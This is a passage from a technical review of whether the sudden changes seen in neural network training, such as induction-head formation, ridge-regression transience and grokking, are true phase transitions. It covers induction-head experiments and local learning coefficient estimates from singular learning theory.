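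The learning rate was still increasing during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlap with the start of the small models' window. This schedule alone cannot explain the bump, because the small one-layer models trained on the same schedule and showed no bump.

To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. A head decides how much attention to give position j by examining a vector called its key, kⱼ. In the modified models the head uses

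s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

instead, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "Dursley" can now contain information about "Mrs" without help from another head. One-layer models with this change did go through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports tests that removed individual heads from the trained small models. In those with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The paper does not repeat these tests on the full-scale models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves.

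### What each measurement can establish

The bump shows when a change occurred during training, but it is not an order parameter, because the loss has no characteristic value on either side of it. A loss of 4 nats, for example, does not indicate whether a model has induction heads, since the loss depends on the size of the model and the text it reads.

The in-context learning score comes closer, because it has a low plateau and a high one. In models from two layers to 13 billion parameters, the high plateau is at about 0.4 nats and lasts for the rest of training. However, the score is a difference between two losses, so it can stay constant while both improve. Larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not measure. Removing heads that are not induction heads often raised the score, apparently because the damaged model had to rely more on context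 for words it could otherwise have predicted. Because the score can improve when the model gets worse, it is hard to treat as a property of a phase.

The prefix-matching score distinguishes induction heads from other heads. But because the score is defined by the circuit it detects, a rise in it shows that the circuit has formed and cannot also show that its formation is a phase transition. A high score alone can also be misleading. In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right tokens but lowered their predicted probability.

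The measurements are more persuasive together because the in-context learning score and the prefix-matching score change at about the same time, even though the first does not refer to any circuit and the second does not refer to natural text. This is good evidence on the fifth question, whether other reasonable measures agree. But all the measurements are plotted against training time, so their agreement concerns an event during training.

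### Does the change sharpen with size?

The published curves cannot show whether the change becomes sharper in larger models. Olsson and colleagues saved the full-scale models only each time the number of training steps doubled, so one snapshot falls at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later. That leaves at most one snapshot of each model between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the period in which the change occurs. A change that took 2 billion tokens could therefore look as steep as one that took 20 million. The small models have a snapshot every 50 million tokens, but they differ only in depth and in whether they include MLP layers. Each model was also trained only once, so a susceptibility cannot be calculated from variation across seeds.

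Later models do not share the same window. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models of about a billion active parameters. The induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in the two models trained on the DCLM dataset, and after about 6 billion in the one trained on the Pile dataset. These figures mark the end of the circuit's growth, so they are not directly comparable with the start of the bump, but they show that the timing depends on the data.

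The same study found a separate change much later in training, when many heads begin to attend to the first token of the text. This change was half complete at 264 billion tokens in one DCLM model, a standard transformer, and at 419 billion in the other, which uses only part of its weights for each token. It was sharp in the first model but gradual in the second and in the standard transformer trained on the Pile. A sharp change in attention can therefore be specific to one combination of data and architecture.

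### Which head takes the role

The natural symmetry to look for is the exchange of attention heads. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, just as swapping hidden units does in a committee machine. Before training, each head in a layer is an equally good candidate to become an induction head, and the initial weights favour one or another. An order parameter based on this symmetry would measure how unequal the heads become, for example by the gap between the layer's highest and average prefix-matching scores.

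In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a task that lets one examine this idea. The model sees two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character from the same class as one of the first two. It has to give the matching label. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model can find the answer only in the context.

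The loss stayed on a plateau at ln 2, where the model gave the two labels equal probability, and then dropped almost to zero. Singh and colleagues measured each head's induction strength, its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. Unlike the prefix-matching score, induction strength has a natural zero. Either label is equally likely to be correct, so a head that ignores the characters averages zero.

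All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction strength, and head 3 became the strongest, so the symmetry between heads broke only partly. Removing head 3 from the trained network lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent, but the network also reached 98 per cent accuracy with head 3 alone. The usual test, removing one head at a time, would not have revealed most of the other heads because they can substitute for one another.

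The sudden drop can occur without breaking this symmetry. Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, which left no other head in that layer to exchange it with. The networks eventually solved the task whichever head was active, and each loss curve still had a plateau and a drop.

### Clamping parts of the circuit

To find out why the drop is sudden, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the circuit in their finished state from the start of training and let the rest learn, which they call clamping. They used head 3 as the only induction head.

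| Clamped from the start | Loss while the rest learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | similar plateau and drop |
| The whole first layer | sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | smooth exponential |

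The model therefore has to learn three parts of the circuit: the previous-token head, character matching, and label copying. This is a case of multi-component learning, and Singh and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a product of three vectors. Earlier accounts had focused on the first two parts and assumed that copying was easy.

Clamping would also remove the phase transition from a magnet. If an experimenter held every spin but one in place, the remaining spin would respond smoothly to temperature. That the drop disappears under clamping shows that it comes from an interaction, which is true of phase transitions but also of much simpler systems. The circuit differs from a magnet in having three interacting parts rather than an unlimited number.

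Separate delays in matching and copying also explain how the data change the timing. Adding more classes of character delayed matching but not copying, while adding more labels delayed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network. The numbers of classes and labels are true control parameters, but in these experiments they affected only when the network learned the task, not whether it did.

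### Deriving the plateau

*How Transformers Get Rich* (E. Wang et al., 2024) derives a plateau and a rapid rise from gradient flow. The model has to learn two tasks at once, copying the input from a fixed position near the end of the sequence and doing what an induction head does. A parameter α sets the weight of the first task relative to the second.

The model learns at least 99 per cent of the fixed-position task while it has learned no more than 1 per cent of the induction task. A plateau follows, whose length is proportional to

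(1 + α)² L ln(1/σ) / w².

Here L is the sequence length, σ is the size of the initial weights, and w sets how selective the target induction head is. During the plateau, the weight that does the matching grows exponentially from σ. It grows slowly because matching depends on the product of two small weights, whereas attention to a fixed position depends on only one. The induction task also contributes less to the initial loss, by a factor of about L.

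As in the two-weight example, smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau but hardly affect the rise. Doubling L slows the plateau and the rise equally, so a longer sequence delays the transition without sharpening it, at least in this model. α also affects only the timing, because the model eventually learns both tasks at every value the theorem covers.

Wang and colleagues trained the first layer to completion before starting on the second. This made the proof possible but removed the interaction between layers that Singh and colleagues found in their experiments. The derived plateau comes from the matching step alone.

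Newer work trains the layers together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes training with 19 numbers, three of which make up the induction head. Training only those three gave very similar dynamics. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a broad class of tasks, gradient descent keeps the weights in a certain low-dimensional space if they start there. They also found in experiments, but did not prove, that training draws the weights towards this space. If a few numbers can reproduce the drop in loss, the drop doesn't depend on millions of weights.

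Some transformers in this low-dimensional setting can solve the task with more than one circuit. Musat and colleagues found that the initial weights determine which circuit the model learns, with sharp boundaries between the regions that lead to each. They call these boundaries phase transitions, but perfectly sharp boundaries also occur in systems with only two coordinates, such as a ball that rolls into one valley or another depending on which side of a ridge it is released.

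### The direction of escape

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain why training moves off the plateau toward an induction head. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the supply of chains is unlimited, the network cannot memorize them, and it predicts best by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which an induction head can do.

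They used the symmetry between states to reduce the transformer to eight parameters plus its positional settings. The transition depends mainly on δ, the strength of attention to the previous state, and β, the strength of matching. In a simple calculation, the loss near the plateau depends only on the product βδ, as in the two-weight example. By that calculation, making both numbers positive would reduce the loss exactly as much as making both negative, but every network in the study moved towards positive values.

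Correlations in finite sequences break the tie. In a random Markov chain, for instance, the next state is slightly more likely than average to repeat the state before the current one, which favours a positive δ. For a sequence of length N, gradient flow near the plateau is approximately

dβ/dt = I·H/(3N), dδ/dt = F/(3N),

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and I and F are positive constants set by the chains. The time to the drop therefore grows as N/ln N, so going from 256 states to 1,024 makes it about 3.2 times as long. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this scaling in simplified transformers. They also removed the correlation that drives δ, and δ then grew as the square of time instead of linearly, as predicted.

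They call these effects symmetry-breaking biases. The data act like a weak external field on a magnet, pushing every run the same way, so this differs from the symmetry breaking in a magnet without a field.

### Varying the number of tasks

Gibson and colleagues also varied a control parameter, the number K of different ten-state Markov chains in the training data. When K is small, a network can memorize all the chains and work out which one produced a given sequence. An induction head becomes more useful as K grows, because it also works for chains the network has never seen.

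They distinguished these strategies with two attention measures, which they call order parameters. The first measures how much the first layer attends to the previous state. The second, the induction parameter, measures how much the second layer attends to states that followed earlier copies of the current one. Only the second separates generalization from memorization, because some memorizing networks also attend to the previous state.

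Of 64 networks trained at a first threshold of about K = 94 chains, most either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps. The plotted transition in the induction parameter is also steep, but Gibson and colleagues shifted each seed's curve so that all of them cross at the same K. The plot therefore shows that individual seeds change abruptly, but not how much the threshold varies between them. It also uses the highest value each network reached during training, so it does not describe the final state.

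The first threshold depends on whether the model memorizes or forms an induction head faster. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, while an induction head takes about the same time to form for any K above the threshold, and whichever circuit gets ahead suppresses the other. Slowing the gradient for the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. This intervention changes neither the loss function nor its minima, so it would not have moved a boundary between equilibrium phases.

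Between this threshold and a second one, the induction head forms and later gives way to memorization. The time until memorization takes over grows with K, approximately as (7,000 − K)⁻², which implies that it never takes over beyond about 7,000 chains. Ignoring an offset in the fit, the wait would be 25 times as long at 6,300 chains as at 3,500. The second threshold is a better candidate for a static transition because it concerns where training ends up.

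It also suggests a better order parameter, the fraction of chains the network memorizes, which would be zero above the threshold and positive below it. This fraction declines once K passes about 256, and extrapolating the decline gives a threshold near 5,000, roughly consistent with the other estimate. Both estimates are extrapolations, and the one from the memorized fraction extrapolates to the end of training as well as to larger K.

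Gibson and colleagues did not test whether either threshold sharpens as the network grows. The second threshold would also move with network size. In a reduced model of the memorizing circuit, this threshold grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of the vector that identifies the chain, up to about 100 dimensions, and fell tenfold when they removed one layer from the part that reads this vector. A finite-size test would therefore have to increase K along with the network, and the right proportion is unknown.

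The two thresholds help reconcile older explanations of why the diversity of training tasks matters, a question Raventós and colleagues studied for regression in 2023. In 2024, Nguyen and Reddy explained the change from memorization to generalization by differences in learning speed, and Lu and colleagues developed an asymptotic theory for linear attention, a simplified form of attention that can be solved in a large-size limit. Gibson and colleagues argue that learning speed sets the first threshold and the network's capacity probably sets the second.

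Theory can also derive a diversity threshold without limiting the amount of data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) considers a transformer that can learn either an induction head or a shortcut based on position, a choice similar to the one between positional and semantic attention. A whole number ℓ varies between training sequences, with probability q(ℓ). The measure of diversity is

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) / (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all ℓ).

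R is 1 if ℓ never varies. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, R is about 0.34, and if the range extends to 1,000, R is about 0.13. The paper proves that, with infinite data, the trained transformer generalizes to new kinds of sequence when R is below one value and fails on some of them when R is above another. The trained network's behavior therefore depends on R, a control parameter. But the theorem gives two bounds rather than a single critical value, so it leaves open whether the change between them is a jump.

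## Evidence from loss-landscape geometry: the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC, or λ) depends only on the shape of the loss around a network's weights, so unlike the prefix-matching score, it doesn't require someone to have already described the circuit being looked for. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models with redundant parameters, such as neural networks. The theory predicts phase transitions as the number of training samples grows, but ordinary training is not Bayesian learning, so applying the prediction to it requires a further argument.

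### The volume of low-loss settings

The loss is degenerate at a minimum if some changes to the weights leave it the same, or nearly the same. To measure this, take a small ball around the minimum and let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in it whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a correction that often equals 1. The exponent λ is the LLC.

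For a single weight with loss w², the low-loss settings run from −√ε to √ε, so λ = ½. A loss of w⁴ gives λ = ¼, and a weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0. If ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the volume falls by a factor of 100 for w² and 10 for w⁴, and stays the same for the weight with no effect. When weights enter the loss as separate terms, their contributions add up, so d ordinary quadratic directions give λ = d/2. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares λ to an effective parameter count. It also stresses that λ doesn't measure curvature. A loss of 100w² has the same λ as w², because the extra steepness changes only c.

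Another advantage is that λ stays the same under a change of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out. The weight norm lacks this property. But exact values of λ are hard to derive. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an earlier upper bound was far from known values in some cases, and derives a new one that covers singular points.

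### An estimate from sampling

For larger networks, researchers use an estimator that Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced. It starts a random walk at the trained weights w* and samples nearby weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβℓ(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²).

Here ℓ is the loss on n samples, β is an inverse temperature, and γ sets the strength of a restraint that keeps the walk near its start. The estimate is

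λ̂ = nβ(average ℓ during the walk − ℓ(w*)).

In a degenerate region, the walk can move far without raising the loss much, so λ̂ is low. When the walk is unrestrained, the formula correctly gives ½ for a quadratic direction and ¼ for a quartic one.

The restraint makes the estimate depend on curvature. A quadratic direction with second derivative h contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) instead of ½. For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues report settings that correspond to nβ ≈ 21.7 and γ = 100. With these settings, a direction with h = 4.6 contributes ¼ and one with h = 0.1 contributes about 0.01, although each contributes ½ to λ itself. A change in λ̂ during training could therefore reflect changes in curvature as well as degeneracy.

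### When one region takes over from another

In Bayesian learning, the posterior probability of a weight setting after n samples is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nℓ), where ℓ is now the average negative log likelihood. The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of its total posterior probability, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

The posterior mostly keeps settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's minimum L. By the volume law, these occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. This gives the leading terms of Watanabe's free energy formula,

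F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The first term favors accuracy and the second favors degeneracy, but the first grows faster as data accumulate, so a more accurate region with a high λ can overtake a less accurate one with a low λ.

Suppose the second region's loss is lower by 0.05 and its λ is higher by 5. The free energies are equal when 0.05n = 5 log n, which happens at n ≈ 647. The table shows how quickly the odds in favour of the second region move from 1:9 to 9:1 in this case and two others.

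| Loss lower by | λ higher by | Switch at n | Samples from 1:9 to 9:1 | Share of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 647 | 104 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 9,118 | 99 | 1.1% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 9,118 | 987 | 11% |

The switch becomes sharper relative to its location as the difference in λ, Δλ, grows. Its width as a share of n is about 4.4/[Δλ(log n − 1)], so Δλ plays much the same role as the number of spins in a magnet. The absolute width hardly changes between the first two rows, much as in the logistic curve of the two-weight example, where the delay grew but the rise time did not. But the horizontal axis here, n, is a true control parameter, because an experimenter can hold it at 647, sample for as long as necessary, and find both regions occupied.

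These numbers describe the average loss, but in a real dataset the difference in loss between the two regions varies from sample to sample. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.2, the first switch typically comes about 120 samples earlier or later, so averaging over datasets makes the switch look more gradual.

In this calculation, the sample size n both moves the system between regions and determines how sharply the posterior concentrates on one of them. In a magnet, temperature and size play these roles separately. We can separate them here by holding n fixed and altering the data distribution to change the loss gap between the regions. The odds then move from 1:9 to 9:1 when the gap changes by 4.4/n, which is 0.0044 for 1,000 samples and 0.00044 for 10,000. This is an ordinary first-order transition that sharpens with n. In their attention model, Cui and colleagues instead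 used samples per dimension as the control parameter and the dimension as the size.

### Heat capacity

In physics, λ corresponds to heat capacity, the rate at which average energy rises with temperature. If the energy is nℓ and the temperature T is 1/β, the formula for λ̂ gives an average energy of λT above the minimum, so the heat capacity is λ. Each quadratic direction contributes ½ to λ, just as each quadratic degree of freedom in a classical gas contributes ½ to the heat capacity in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1.

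Heat capacity is a property of a phase, but it doesn't always distinguish one phase from another. Ice near 0 °C and steam near 100 °C both need about 2.1 joules to warm one gram by one degree, although their densities differ more than a thousandfold. The order parameter for two regions of weight space would be something that differs between them, such as an overlap or the presence of a circuit. λ helps determine where the switch between regions occurs, but it may be the same in both.

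The best argument for using λ as a marker is that physicists have found transitions through heat capacity before they knew the order parameter. They measured a sharp peak in liquid helium's heat capacity near 2.2 kelvin several years before anyone discovered that the liquid was a superfluid below that temperature. λ is also better motivated than most network statistics because it appears in the free energy. *Patterning* (2026) emphasizes that when two solutions have equal loss, λ determines which one the posterior favours. Researchers can also choose λ before seeing any training curve, which answers part of the fifth question. However, physicists measured helium in equilibrium at different temperatures, whereas most plots of λ̂ follow a network through training.

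### Polygons in the superposition model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the free energy formula on a network small enough for exact values of λ. They used the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues with six features and two hidden dimensions, and made only one feature active at a time. Each feature is then an arrow in a plane. They found critical points of the loss where the arrows form a regular polygon, and catalogued 18 families of critical points in all. For three of these, they derived both λ and the loss:

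| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon; output for the sixth feature is always zero | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon; output for the sixth feature is always its average | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Here, λ is half the number of independent parameter directions that raise the loss. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, so 17 directions raise it and λ is 17/2. In the first pentagon, small changes to the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its offset also do not affect the loss, so only 14 directions raise it and λ is 14/2.

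The last two arrangements, a pentagon and a hexagon, have the same λ. Chen and colleagues instead classified sampled weights by counting the polygon's corners and the positive offsets, and these counts serve as an order parameter.

The hexagon has a lower loss than the first pentagon but a higher λ, so the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at some sample size n. Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at n = 601 and sampled the posterior at a range of n, with ten datasets for each. The switch appeared between n = 600 and n = 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work at moderate sample sizes, although it is exact only as n goes to infinity.

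Besides the loss and λ, the agreement depends on a constant term for the prior, which favours small weights and therefore the pentagon. Without that term, the formula gives n ≈ 445. The paper's equations are also inconsistent by a factor of two, because the stated likelihood contains half the squared error and the loss in the prediction contains all of it. Using half the squared error in the prediction would move the switch to n ≈ 1,300, so the published prediction matches only if the sampler used the full squared error.

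The predicted switch is broad because the values of λ for these two arrangements differ by only 1.5. The odds between them should move from 1:9 to 9:1 over about 240 samples, or 40 per cent of the critical n. The experiment confirms that the preferred region changes, but a network of this size cannot show a sharp transition.

### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

Chen and colleagues distinguish Bayesian transitions from dynamical ones. In a Bayesian transition, one region overtakes another in posterior probability as the number of samples n increases. In a dynamical transition, a training run moves between critical points, as in the escape from the plateau in the two-weight example, and n can stay the same throughout.

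Chen and colleagues trained the same model by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 samples. One set of runs started near a square arrangement so that they would pass through high-loss critical points. Another 400 runs started from weights sampled from the posterior at n = 100. The loss settled on plateaus that matched the catalogue. In one run, the network moved from one square arrangement to another and then to a pentagon, and λ̂ jumped each time the loss dropped. For the most degenerate squares, the standard sampler settings produced negative estimates. These values are errors, because λ is always positive, but Chen and colleagues report that the estimates still ranked the arrangements correctly.

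The same critical points therefore appear in both kinds of learning, but the transitions between them need not match. None of the training runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the clearest switch in the Bayesian experiment. Chen and colleagues say this may be because the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier. In the other direction, they hypothesize that whenever training moves from one critical point to another, the posterior also shifts from the first to the second at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

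If the constant terms are ignored, the hypothesis only requires λ to rise, since training already lowers the loss. If λ falls too, the new region is preferable at every n and no Bayesian switch occurs. In all the transitions that Chen and colleagues observed, λ̂ rose. When they included the constant terms, they found support for a Bayesian counterpart in all but two cases, which were inconclusive because the switch would occur at very small n.

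The hypothesis is limited because it concerns only which of two regions is more probable, and both can be extremely improbable when their order changes. For example, training sometimes moved from the first pentagon to the second. By the paper's formula, these two change order in posterior probability at n ≈ 1,594, by which point the hexagon is more than 100 million times as probable as either. Almost no sample from the posterior would reveal the change. The hypothesis also does not predict how many training steps a transition will take.

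### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied λ̂ to two networks whose critical points are unknown: a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters, and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression in context. In each sequence, the transformer received input-output pairs that followed a different hidden linear rule, and had to predict the output for a new input.

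They estimated λ at many checkpoints and divided training into stages at the points where the λ̂ curve was flat. They then looked for changes in each network's behavior.

| Model and steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| Language, 0–900 | predicts from the current token alone |
| Language, 900–6,500 | uses positions and learns common short sequences |
| Language, 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads develop; λ̂ falls |
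| Language, 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
| Language, after 17,000 | no significant change found |
| Regression, 0–1,000 | learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression, 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples |
| Regression, 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights shrink to zero; λ̂ falls |
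| Regression, after 320,000 | no significant change found |

The stages in this table correspond to transitions rather than phases. Hoogland and colleagues interpret each flat stretch as a brief period when the network is near a stable solution, and the long interval between two flat stretches as a change from one solution to the next. A physicist would call only the flat stretches "phases". Learning to use the examples took 39,000 steps, so a transition identified by this method need not be sudden.

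Because the stages cover all of training, every change falls within one of them, so a change is informative only when it lines up with a boundary between stages. Two changes in the language model line up with the boundary around step 900. Its predictions came closest to two-token statistics, and removing its position information began to hurt its performance. Other changes cross the boundaries. Attention to the previous token rose through both the third and fourth stages, and the heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to work together in the second.

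The method has several weaknesses, most of which Hoogland and colleagues discuss:

- **Checkpoints are not minima.** λ is defined at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. In the two-weight example, the plateau occurs near a saddle, where a freely moving walk would find lower losses. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by using a strong restraint, and regard the reason for this stability as an open problem.
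- **The sampler needs tuning.** Its step size, temperature and restraint all matter, and settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. The language-model estimates used 20 walks of only 200 steps each.
- **The flat stretches depend on choices.** Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve and measured its slope against the logarithm of time, so a given slope per step counts 320 times as much at step 320,000 as at step 1,000. True peaks and troughs are the same on either axis. Where the curve only levels off, however, the boundary depends on how small a slope counts as flat.
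- **There were few runs.** All five random seeds reproduced the first four language stages and all the regression stages. In three of the five, the last language stage split into two.

Confusing λ̂ with curvature is less of a concern in the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues computed the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These two measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries, and curvature sometimes fell while λ̂ rose. The researchers do not report the same comparison for the language model, where the restraint was stronger relative to the loss.

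The falls in λ̂ do not fit easily with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The language model's λ̂ decreased between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the previous-token heads were developing. If the loss also falls during such a stage, the later solution has lower free energy to leading order at every sample size. The leading terms therefore predict no switch, although constant terms could still produce one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories of development do not account for these stages.

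### A general solution that fades

A theory of λ is more useful if it can predict how changing the task alters training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested this by limiting the number M of hidden linear rules in the training data. A network can learn ridge regression, which works for any rule, or it can memorize the M rules and work out which one fits the examples. Memorizing gives a lower loss for every finite M, but the advantage shrinks as M grows.

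The free energy formula suggests three regimes. For small M, the memorizing solution should have both a lower loss and a lower λ, so training should go straight to it. For intermediate M, its λ should be higher than the general solution's, so the general solution should appear first and the memorizing solution should later replace it. For large M, the loss gap is so small that the switch would come very late. In the third row of the earlier table, a tenfold smaller loss gap moves the switch from 647 samples to 9,118.

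Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters at values of M from 1 to 32,768, and also with an unlimited supply of rules. Between M = 16 and M = 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new rules fell and then rose. At M = 362 and above they stayed close to ridge regression, and at 182 and 256 the result was intermediate. The estimated λ of the trained networks rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where ridge regression began to appear as a temporary solution.

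This supports the account because the order of the regimes follows from quantities unrelated to the training curves. The comparison of λ values is indirect, though, because Carroll and colleagues estimated λ only for fully trained networks, so the value for ridge regression came from networks with large M. λ depends on the data as well as the network, so the same solution might have a different value when M is 32. The estimates for memorizing networks also unexpectedly stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which may mean that these networks had learned only an approximation.

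M is a proper control parameter, and the distance between a network's predictions and those of each ideal solution is a good candidate for an order parameter. Carroll and colleagues could write down the two ideal solutions in advance, and they measured these distances for each network. The distances show which solution a network came closer to, and λ explains why training might favor one over the other.

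The theory does not explain why the networks with large M never moved from ridge regression to memorization. According to the formula, networks should eventually memorize at any finite M. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training was too short, that the networks lacked capacity, or that training differs from Bayesian learning in some important way. Gibson and colleagues' experiments with Markov chains suggest that capacity can set such a threshold.

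### Grokking and solutions with equal loss

Grokking runs in the opposite direction, from a complicated memorizing solution to a simpler one that generalizes. Both fit the training data almost perfectly, so their difference in λ matters more than their difference in loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives λ for small networks with quadratic units, both when their features stay almost fixed and when they change during training. In its experiments, λ̂ tracked the onset of generalization and correlated with how severe the grokking was.

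The free energy formula cannot explain the delay in grokking, however. If two solutions have equal loss, its leading terms give the one with the lower λ a lower free energy at any n above 1, and n does not change during a grokking run. That solution therefore has the lower free energy from the first training step, and how long the network takes to reach it depends on how training moves the weights.

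If two solutions have equal losses, the Bayesian posterior can switch from one to the other only if a constant term, such as the prior, initially favours the solution with the higher λ. The switch is gradual unless the values of λ differ greatly. For the odds of the lower-λ solution to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, n has to grow by a factor of 81 if the values differ by 1, a factor of 2.4 if they differ by 5, and a factor of 1.09 if they differ by 50.

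In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to connect the free energy to rates of change by testing an Arrhenius-style exponential escape law, like the one Ersoy and Wiesner proposed for grokking, on modular arithmetic and the superposition model. Lakkapragada also measured how λ̂ grows with problem difficulty in several simpler families of models. Some results matched known scaling laws and others departed from theory, even though these models are much easier to analyse than a transformer.

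*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) makes a more modest claim about λ̂, treating the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a separate small Bayesian model. On this reading, λ̂ can describe a checkpoint without implying that training follows the posterior of the whole network. But a change in λ̂ between two checkpoints is then a difference between two local models, and is no longer evidence of a switch within one distribution.

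### The dispute over larger networks

People were already discussing these questions when Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure develops during training, announced its work. Timaeus argued that its approach would be a good investment if many important structures form in phase transitions, and said that finding out whether they do was one of its top priorities. In an online discussion of the announcement, a critic asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models.

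The critic accepted that many large networks have S-shaped loss curves, but knew of no clear case where the minimum of some energy had moved, as the physical definition of a phase transition requires. The critic thought multi-component learning probably explains the sudden formation of induction heads without such a change. The critic also wanted researchers to state whether they have only observed an S-shaped curve or are also claiming a phase transition as its mechanism.

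A defender of the approach replied that Bayesian and dynamical transitions should be kept apart. A Bayesian transition is first-order in the physicist's sense if the posterior is read as a distribution over energies, while a dynamical transition belongs to the theory of dynamical systems. Singular learning theory connects the two because critical points of the loss govern both. The defender argued that, at large n, the only real obstacle to a dynamical transition having a Bayesian counterpart is that λ has to rise, which researchers can check by estimating λ. The defender conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in larger networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

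The two sides agreed that the toy examples of multi-component learning are dynamical transitions. The critic guessed that it would also be easy to prove a Bayesian transition for them, and the two-weight product supports this. Suppose the loss per sample is ½(s − ab)² and the prior on each weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The most probable weights are exactly zero until the number of samples n reaches 1/(sσ²), which is 100 for s = 1 and σ = 0.1, and then grow continuously. The prior acts as weight decay whose strength per sample falls as n increases, so this is the continuous transition of Ziyin and Ueda in another form. It becomes sharp as the prior narrows. However, the zero state is a saddle of the loss, and the transition depends entirely on the prior, which the free energy formula treats as a minor correction. It does not involve competition between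 two values of λ, so a dynamical transition can have a Bayesian counterpart without a rise in λ.

Timaeus later reported that its first months of research had significantly reduced its uncertainty about how common phase transitions are and whether researchers can detect them. The stages in the 3-million-parameter model support the claim about detection, since λ̂ uses no information about attention heads and still marked the period when the induction circuit formed. They do not answer the critic, because the horizontal axis is training time and λ̂ fell during one of the stages. A more direct test would be to train that model with noise on datasets of several fixed sizes, from starting points with and without an induction circuit, until the share of networks that have one no longer depends on the starting point. The critic would have an example if that share then switched at a critical dataset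 size, and did so more sharply where the two solutions differed more in λ.
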